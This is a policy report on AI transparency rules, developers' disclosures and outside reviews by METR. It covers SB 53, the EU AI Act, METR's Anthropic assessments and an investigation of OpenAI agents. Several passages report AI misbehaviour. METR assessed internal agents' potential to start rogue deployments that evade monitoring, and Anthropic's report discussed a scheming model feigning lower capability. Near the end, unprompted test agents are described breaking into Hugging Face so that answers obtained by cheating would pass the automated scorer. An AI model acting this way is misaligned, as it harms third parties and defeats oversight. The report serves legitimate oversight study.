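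SB 53 requires three kinds of regular disclosure from developers, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, a developer must publish a transparency report. Large developers must also send quarterly summaries of internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts these summaries from California's public-records law, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the company has published. SB 53 also requires developers to report incidents, but Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that this requirement did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident.

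According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework has to explain, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights and governs internal use, and the transparency report summarizes the model's capabilities, its intended uses, risk assessment results, the company's safeguards and any third-party evaluations.

The developer largely sets its own standards within these headings. One company could promise to run a named biology test before every release and withhold any model that scores above a stated level, while another could promise only to assess biological risks "as appropriate". An official could catch the first company breaking its promise but would struggle to catch the second. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California makes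 as it implements the law. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The developer names its web crawlers and the large public datasets it used, and lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. It gives the total amount of text only as a range, and the middle option runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The Act also requires technical documentation, which officials can request but the public can't. The Code of Practice includes a form for this documentation, with fields for the number of weights, the amount of training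 data and the training compute.

These documents differ a lot in how far anyone can check them:

| Field | Document | What a reader could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Languages and types of output | SB 53 transparency report | The product itself |
| Crawlers and most-scraped domains | EU training-content summary | Website owners' server logs |
| Weights, amount of training data and compute | EU documentation form | One another, and outside estimates from chips and power |
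| Involvement of outside evaluators | SB 53 transparency report | The evaluators' own reports |
| Results of risk assessments | SB 53 transparency report | New tests on the released model, if the developer names the tests and settings |
| Risks from internal use | SB 53 quarterly summary | Almost nothing outside the company |

Officials can make some checks using only the form. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, as in the earlier estimate for Llama 3.1. A form that lists 400 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens and 9 × 10²⁴ operations looks inconsistent, because the formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵. The two figures fall on opposite sides of the AI Act's threshold, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. But many models use only some of their weights for each token, and one that used a quarter of them would need 9 ×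 10²⁴ operations, matching the form. Software can run this check on every filing within seconds, and officials could use one extra field, for the number of weights used per token, to see whether the mismatch is innocent.

### What companies publish in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies tell the public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover each company's flagship model, the resources that went into it and its use after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The team then sent each company its scores and let it respond.

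The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, formed a middle group that averaged 36. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about how customers may use their models.

The companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, where they earned 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for data on how people use the models, 26% for training compute and 29% for the models' impact. They scored highest on safeguards for customers who build on the models (75%), followed by release practices and acceptable-use policies (69% each). Developers thus disclose more about rules for other people than about matters that only they can know. The developers of the models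 that probably took the most computing to train disclosed the least about that computing.

A regulator would probably care most about evaluations. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only two published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM's risk tests were reproducible. None of the companies adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, even a careful reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

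The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because only nine indicators stayed the same, Wan and colleagues made several others stricter, and the set of companies changed. Some of the decline was real, though. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, and Google published the one for Gemini 2.5 late (Stanford University, 2025).

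Disclosures about products built on these models have similar gaps. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers systems that act on a user's behalf, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related fields.

### An AI agent searches the same documents

Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent, built on Claude 4, search for the same information as the human team for the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found information the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on eight. It did at least as well as the humans for every company, although the human search had taken weeks of work. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check its findings.

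The agent's advantage depended on the subject. It found extra material on 3 to 14 indicators per company about how companies distribute and monitor their models, where the information is scattered over many web pages. It added at most one on training data, compute and other development resources. Wan and colleagues think this is because the resource indicators require close reading of a few long documents. If so, newer models would probably do better. But two of the six companies, Midjourney and Mistral, earned no points for these indicators, so there may have been little to find.

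Asking the companies also turned up information. After seeing their first scores, companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 disclosures, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. In 2024, when companies first submitted reports for the index, they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. The points gained aren't quite comparable with the number of indicators on which the agent found extra material, because that material need not have changed a score. Still, a few weeks of correspondence seem to have added about as much as a thorough machine search and, unlike the search, could produce unpublished facts.

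### Comparing filings over time

The index compares companies once a year, but an AI system could do so whenever a new document appears. It might detect that a developer had dropped a test since its last model, or had raised the score at which it considers a model dangerous. It could also check company claims against outside evidence, for instance by comparing a stated training time with the construction dates of the company's data centers. Free Systems' *Model Cards* already lets visitors compare developers' safety evidence across models and find gaps in their reporting.

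In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared US companies' financial reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's earlier reports. Companies that changed their wording a lot tended to have worse results later and were more likely to go bankrupt. An investor who bet against them and bought shares in companies that changed little would have earned up to 1.88 percentage points a month more than standard models of risk predict. Share prices did not react when the reports came out, so investors had apparently missed public information.

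This is good evidence that people leave a lot of information unused in documents they are free to read. A regulator would find it harder to learn which changes matter in AI developers' documents. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen could learn this from thousands of companies and years of later profits and bankruptcies. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and few of their documents can yet be compared with a clear outcome. An AI system could list every change in a developer's framework, but without much of a track record to go on, it would have to judge from the content whether a change was a warning.

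### What machine-readable filings changed

To make financial statements easier to compare, the US Securities and Exchange Commission phased in a requirement between 2009 and 2011 for public companies to file them in XBRL, a language that attaches a standard label to every number. Software can then extract, say, every company's research spending without interpreting each company's layout.

The early effects were disappointing. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White found in 2014 that in the first year, the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of companies that had to use XBRL, relative to other companies. This gap tends to grow when some traders know more than others, so the investors with the best software may have benefited first. In 2018, Nilabhra Bhattacharya, Young Jun Cho and Jae Kim reported that small investment institutions had since gained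 relative to large ones. Similarly, if an AI agency cannot afford good tools, rivals and investors could learn more than the agency does from developers' structured disclosures.

In a 2019 study of footnotes, Blankespoor found that when companies had to label the individual numbers in their footnotes, they began to report more numbers there than similar companies that did not yet have to. Making information easier to process therefore led companies to supply more of it. The theorem about fixed evidence does not cover this effect, because the companies changed how much evidence they supplied in response to the readers.

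XBRL works well partly because accountants had already agreed on what most of the numbers mean and auditors check the statements. Companies share a definition of "revenue", but there is no standard measure of "substantial uplift to a novice who wants to make a weapon", so labelling a claim about uplift makes it easy to find but no more precise.

### Wording for machine readers

Companies may also adapt in ways that make machine reading less useful. Cao, Jiang and colleagues studied about 360,000 annual and quarterly reports that US companies filed from 2003 to 2016 in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2020). They counted a download as a machine's if it came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that requested the filings of more than 50 companies in one day. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016.

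Companies that expected more machine readers wrote reports that machines could process more easily. A one-standard-deviation rise in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation rise in machine readability, whereas downloads by other readers made no meaningful difference. Trading also began sooner after filings with many machine downloads, and both effects would suit a regulator.

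Companies also changed their tone. For years, researchers had measured the mood of a report by counting words from a general Harvard list of negative terms. The list worked badly for finance because it included neutral business words such as "tax" and "liability". In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial reports, which soon became standard in trading software. Cao and colleagues compared the third of companies that expected the most machine readers with the third that expected the fewest. The two groups' use of words on the new list, relative to the Harvard list, followed parallel trends until 2010. After the new list came out, companies with many machine readers used its words less, and the groups diverged. Cao and colleagues point out in a summary of the study that use of the Harvard words showed no such break, which makes it hard to explain the change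 as a general shift towards cheerful writing. Managers of companies with many machine readers also spoke in more positive and excited tones on calls with investors, where software can analyze their voices.

In a later version of their paper, Cao and colleagues found that companies managed their tone more when they had more to gain, such as when they needed outside financing, and when they faced less risk of lawsuits. Frontier developers need a great deal of outside financing. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with over $500 million in annual revenue, the law's revenue threshold for a "large" developer. A company can also avoid alarming words without saying anything false.

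Current AI systems are much harder to fool than a word list because they can recognize euphemisms, but developers have the same systems or better ones. A developer that knows which model an agency uses can run a draft through it and rewrite the passages that raise concern until none do. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some companies' investor-relations departments already test drafts on software this way. A regulator can make this harder by reading with several models and keeping its prompts secret. It would do better to base its scores on numbers and records, because a developer can usually soften its wording without lying but can't change a number that way.

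### When silence is informative

A company that doesn't want to lie about a bad result can leave it out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that this should not work if readers can verify what companies do disclose.

Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 5, each equally common, and each company can either prove its product's quality or say nothing. If buyers assume that a silent company is average, they expect a 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 gain by disclosing. Once they do, the remaining companies average 2, and those with a 3 gain by disclosing too. The average among silent companies then falls to 1.5, so companies with a 2 also gain by disclosing. Only companies with a 1 have nothing to gain, so buyers can conclude that any company that stays silent has a product of the worst quality.

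This argument assumes that disclosures are verifiable and cheap, and that readers know the company has the information. The last assumption often fails for AI developers, because a reader of a safety report can't tell whether the developer hid a test or never ran it. If the argument did hold, a regulator would hardly need the power to demand test results. It could announce that it would treat any missing result as the worst possible one, and developers would volunteer every result better than that.

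Suppose 30 of 100 models would fail a certain test for dangerous abilities. Developers run it on 60 of the models, chosen without regard to their danger, then publish the 42 passes and hide the 18 failures. Readers see no result for 58 models. Of these, 18 failed and another 12 would have failed if tested, so a reader who sees no result for a model should raise the estimated probability that it would fail from 30% to 52%. If developers had tested only ten models, the estimate would rise to just 32%. Rare testing therefore benefits developers who want to withhold results without raising suspicion.

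### Why readers trust silence too much

Even when readers know that a company has the information, they may draw too weak a conclusion from its silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high guesses, so, as in the example above, every sender with a number above 1 should have revealed it.

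Unraveling was only partial. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. The senders chose sensibly given how they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were correct on average. In an earlier draft, Jin and colleagues blamed the failure of unraveling on the receivers' inferences. Receivers were more skeptical when they learned the true number after each guess.

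The receivers' task in the game was easier than a regulator's. They knew that the sender had a number, which numbers were possible and which were bad. They also saw that the sender had chosen not to disclose it. An official reading a 200-page safety report first has to notice that a result is missing.

An AI reader should be good at noticing omissions. It can check every report against a list of tests that other developers published, or that the same developer published last time, and fatigue won't make it miss omissions late in a long report. It can also do the arithmetic in the 100-model example without mistakes. Developers of such a reader could train it on thousands of simulated games, or on old filings whose omissions later came to light, to give it the repeated feedback that human receivers lacked.

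There is less reason to expect an AI system to draw the right conclusion about a particular developer. The 52% answer depends on how often developers run the test, which the reports don't include. Regulators also get little feedback, because they rarely learn what a company left out. Jin and colleagues' experiment used only human receivers, so it can't show how an AI system would interpret a missing result. A system trained on human writing might well be as trusting as people are, while one trained to be suspicious might treat every test a developer never ran as a cover-up.

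An agency can solve part of the problem without AI by adopting a written rule that a missing result counts as a failure until the developer shows otherwise. This rule corrects the bias that Jin and colleagues found, but it is fair only if the developer knew in advance which results the agency expected.

### Forms that make reading worthwhile

The simplest improvement is therefore a fixed list of tests, where developers either report each result or mark it "not run" or "withheld". In the example, this would split the 58 models without a reported result into two groups, without developers disclosing any more scores. The 18 with withheld results would have a 100% probability of failure, and the 40 untested ones would stay at 30%. SB 53 has a limited version of this idea. A developer that redacts a published document has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, but the rule covers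 only material that was in the document to begin with.

Fixed fields also make it possible to compare disclosures over time. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed national databases in which developers would enter each model's size, training compute, data and evaluation results before deployment, and confirm or update the entries twice a year. An AI system could search such a database for changes and inconsistencies at almost no cost. However, updates twice a year would be infrequent for systems that a company modifies daily, and registration before public deployment would miss models that never leave the company. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, went further and proposed that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, and about near misses as well as actual harm.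 Agencies would need enough technical skill to analyze these reports, and AI labor could supply that skill.

Some information, such as details of a weapon-related test, is too dangerous to publish, but an agency that is the only reader of a report has to do all the checking itself. When a document is public, outsiders can help check it for free. The owner of a website can see that a crawler visited when the published summary claims it didn't, and a rival's engineers may recognize an implausible figure. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct information into confidential channels.

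Even a perfect form can contain false answers, and machine reading catches them only when they conflict with something else. Officials can catch more by checking a few answers against the company's records. Suppose a developer has falsified 5 of the 100 fields in a filing. If officials check ten fields at random, they have a 42% chance of catching at least one false answer. If they check 30, the chance is 84%. The developer has to answer all 100 truthfully because it can't predict which ones officials will pick. A little access can therefore make a large structured disclosure believable, which makes AI reading of the other fields more useful. Illinois has taken a step in this direction with a 2026 law that, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, requires annual independent audits of large developers' compliance.

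Under California's SB 53, developers submit quarterly summaries of internal risks and choose the wording and level of detail themselves. An AI system could compare each summary with the previous one and detect, for example, that a sentence about monitoring had disappeared. Officials would have to ask the developer why, and SB 53 gives them no routine way to check the answer against the developer's records.

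## Outside reviews that saw unpublished evidence

A few outside reviewers have compared a developer's public account with its private records. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has done this at several companies since 2025 and published its conclusions.

### Four companies in one assessment

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model or models and read their raw written reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and wrote the public report after the companies decided which confidential facts it could disclose.

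METR mainly asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

This conclusion about unreleased models depends on what those models can do and how companies supervise them, so nobody could have reached it by reading public documents. Kwon and Casper say outsiders lack these facts. But METR also used system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), other public literature and its own tests of public models. It combined all this evidence into one judgment, so it is hard to say how much the private evidence affected the result.

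The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, for notice only. However, until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the exercise without public notice. Companies could also redact or anonymize facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without a note.

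Because companies had the right to leave silently, readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part, saw an unflattering private report and withdrew. An unreported test creates the same problem. If METR had published a list of the companies it invited, readers could at least have asked why a company was missing.

METR also acknowledged a weakness in its position, its dependence on good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to be so careful.

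### Objections that needed no access

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. It makes much the same argument in a public and a private version, so METR's reviews of the reports allow a closer comparison.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the report with and without redactions, read an internal critique by Anthropic staff, and asked the company questions in writing and in conversation. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. The redactions were small, and METR thought they struck a reasonable balance between commercial secrecy and openness.

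METR relied on private evidence for one part of the conclusion. It extended its agreement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 based on redacted information about how the models differed. On METR's advice, Anthropic told readers more about that evidence, but readers still had to trust METR's interpretation of it.

Several of METR's objections, by contrast, required only careful thought. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to malicious instructions as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans, and METR replied that the two were largely unrelated. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be less capable. METR answered that such a model might do so to mislead researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

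An AI system could raise objections like these from the public text. Anthropic already uses AI for this kind of checking. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

Such criticism can improve a report without changing its conclusion. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the earlier issues.

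In May 2026, METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic argued that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its broader argument, it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before automating it fully.

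Anyone could have made that last objection from the public argument, but noticing a missing answer requires seeing the individual answers, not just the total. Criticism of the survey's design falls in between, because a reader can suspect that a question is bad but has to see it to be sure.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research had this difficulty with a different Anthropic survey. As part of its criticism, it asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Anthropic had that information, so more analysts could have raised further questions but not answered them.

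METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the February report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This example supports the labor side of the argument, because testing and watching a released model gave better grounds for the conclusion than the developer's own case did.

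If Opus 4.6 could do a research team's job, thousands of customers would probably have noticed. This argument would not apply to a model that only employees use, because the absence of public reports about it would mean very little. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the February report also relied heavily on unpublished internal tests and on monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, so it had more evidence than an ordinary reader of the report.

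### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until recently, an outside review could consist of reading one confidential document. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

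By the time that review appeared, Anthropic had announced a different approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would instead examine the information in depth and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

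METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed test of this approach so far. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside the company between August 12 and October 29, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

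That comes to roughly 1,100 hours of expert work, plus help from AI, compared with 240 hours for the team in the sandbagging game. The assessment's findings therefore reflect much more labor than most audits involve, as well as much more access.

Anthropic supplied measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists staffing data and employee surveys.

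*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, METR had a great deal of information and very little model access. Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

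### How fast the models were improving

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier. It compared the growth of the score since October 2025 with the growth before then. The estimates that Bot Mutiny reports are easier to picture as the amount of progress, at the earlier pace, that now fits into one year:

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress per year |
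|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| The 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | About 24, with 16 or 36 no surprise |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the next row comes from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the test tasks. Most of these fit the data about equally well, according to Brinsa, so an AI system could rerun the analysis ten thousand times without finding out which one is right.

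METR offered two possible explanations for why the figure of 1.4 is so much lower than 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with other developers misleading. Choosing between these explanations would probably require information about how the rivals trained their models, which Anthropic's files are unlikely to contain. A regulator with access to several developers would have an advantage here over an evaluator with deep access to one.

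### What the unreleased models added

Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. He writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for this. According to Brinsa, METR concluded only that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

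Suppose a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year, then gained 20 last year. The cause could be a one-time jump of 10 points, which would imply a gain of 10 next year, or a permanent doubling of the rate, which would imply 20. Last year's total fits both explanations, but the next few models will show which is right. METR could see some of those models before the public did.

The estimate changed less. Adding the newer internal models raised it from about 1.7, in the system card for a recent Haiku model, to about 1.9, and both numbers are well inside the confidence interval. The lower figure came from a document Anthropic had published, so it also depended partly on disclosure. If Anthropic later releases the same models, outsiders will be able to test them, so part of METR's gain was seeing them earlier, which could be valuable in a field where a few months matter. For models that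 Anthropic never releases, outsiders may never learn the scores or when most employees began using them, a date METR needed to place the models on a timeline.

Outsiders' conclusions varied widely before the assessment. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while a system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated at least 1.5 in September. Mowshowitz says METR's result did not surprise him, although METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Some people outside Anthropic were therefore roughly right, but they could not show that the others were wrong.

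Anthropic publicly reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, put this figure into several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagreed with it. Claude checked the mathematics, but no person other than Kwa did.

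Even if Kwa is right, a researcher's output differs from the pace at which models improve. Someone who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run an experiment, and the experiment may fail. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff used emoji to vote on how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. To get from a figure like 8 or 12 to one like 2, an analyst would need to know what slows the rest of the research process. Anthropic redacted METR's details about these bottlenecks.

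### The same estimate in public and in private

The August risk report also discussed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and Brinsa quotes both the public and private versions. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

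According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator pointed to an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so a fact-checker with the private report might have let it pass. But a company with an estimate of 1.3 could have published the same sentence as one with an estimate of 1.97, so nobody could have distinguished the two by analysing the sentence further. Access was clearly the constraint on this question, and reading a single private passage was enough to remove it.

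A regulator might not have needed the passage either. A form requiring the central estimate and a range would have shown how close Anthropic thought it was to two, without officials seeing any training data or code. Commercial secrecy is a weak objection to this, since Anthropic later let METR publish an estimate of about two. Officials would still have to check some of the answers against the developer's records.

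In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But they thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for such risks. METR had access until late October, so it may also have benefited from hindsight.

### Questions that the files did not settle

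After eleven weeks, the METR team still did not all agree on how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain about it.

METR found it especially hard to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI, but guessed about 80%. If the rate of progress has doubled and the contributions add up, then without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

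METR was much more confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A company's records show how much compute it used, so access to them allowed a fairly firm answer. They do not show how quickly the same researchers would have worked without AI. To measure that, Anthropic might have to have some teams work without AI for a while, which would slow a company that is competing with others. Without such an experiment or a good substitute, a regulator could not answer the question even with every existing file or unlimited analysts.

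The assessment supports the claim that access is the binding constraint for some questions but undermines it for others. Access let METR see how close Anthropic's own estimate was to two and gave it newer evidence about the trend. METR also became better informed about the causes of the acceleration, but it remained largely uncertain about them.

### What the public could check

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. METR could tell readers where the redactions mattered, which most company reports don't do. METR had defended Anthropic's small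 redactions in 2025, but it did not endorse the company's reasoning this time.

This leaves the public in roughly the position of a regulator that receives only a developer's summary. METR has more reason than Anthropic to publish unwelcome findings, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

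Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a different standard in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks readers should see enough evidence to judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. Publishing the evidence would also help outsiders tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones.

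Anthropic's reply is somewhat persuasive here, because competitors might be able to speed up their own research using the same details that outsiders would need to check a claim about faster research. Publishing them could then add to the acceleration that worries everyone involved. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar argument while admitting that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. This is a much stronger reason to withhold the material from rivals than from officials who can protect it.

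In late November, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that others would find them hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked that day for a confidential copy by December 11. If the committee receives one, AI tools could help its staff work through the technical material. The staff would still be reading METR's account of the evidence, without the underlying data or the chance to question the researchers METR interviewed.

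## Incident records: the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation and the reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes only six days on site, compared with eleven weeks for the Anthropic assessment. But the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free AI access from OpenAI, or about $22,000 per investigator per day on site. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files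 from the message board.

The investigators could request more data and question staff, but they could not query the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either. The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test contributed to their behavior. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the published report.

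### What AI labor made possible

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, one person would need about 250 hours to read a single transcript and about 180 years of full-time work to read them all. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, AI agents could read the same text once in about 16 minutes. METR wrote that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

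The investigators used AI agents to search the transcripts for twelve kinds of behavior, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents at no benefit to themselves, and to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. This work showed that the attacking agents targeted Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had obtained by cheating. It corrected a common account that they wanted to steal the answers to their test, which they had worked out how to generate within hours of finding one another. A developer that believed that account might have responded by hiding the answers better, which would have done little about the agents' main motive.

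AI agents also made up for missing timestamps. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing available. The agents found places where a transcript happened to show a clock time, then estimated the times in between. METR tested the method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, even though the test favored stretches with many clock readings. The estimates were good enough to follow the attack, but an official trying to establish when staff could first have noticed it would want the original times.

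### How better data changed the findings

The investigators began their first visit with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They later received about 200 more, and the full record of the message board arrived late on the last day. They told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions from this material and asked for broader data. OpenAI said this data would take substantial extra time to assemble and invited them back to work with what they had.

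On the second visit, the investigators checked how much of the activity their transcripts missed. Of 15 randomly chosen messages about the attack, they could trace only three to an agent in the transcripts. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators could then trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set.

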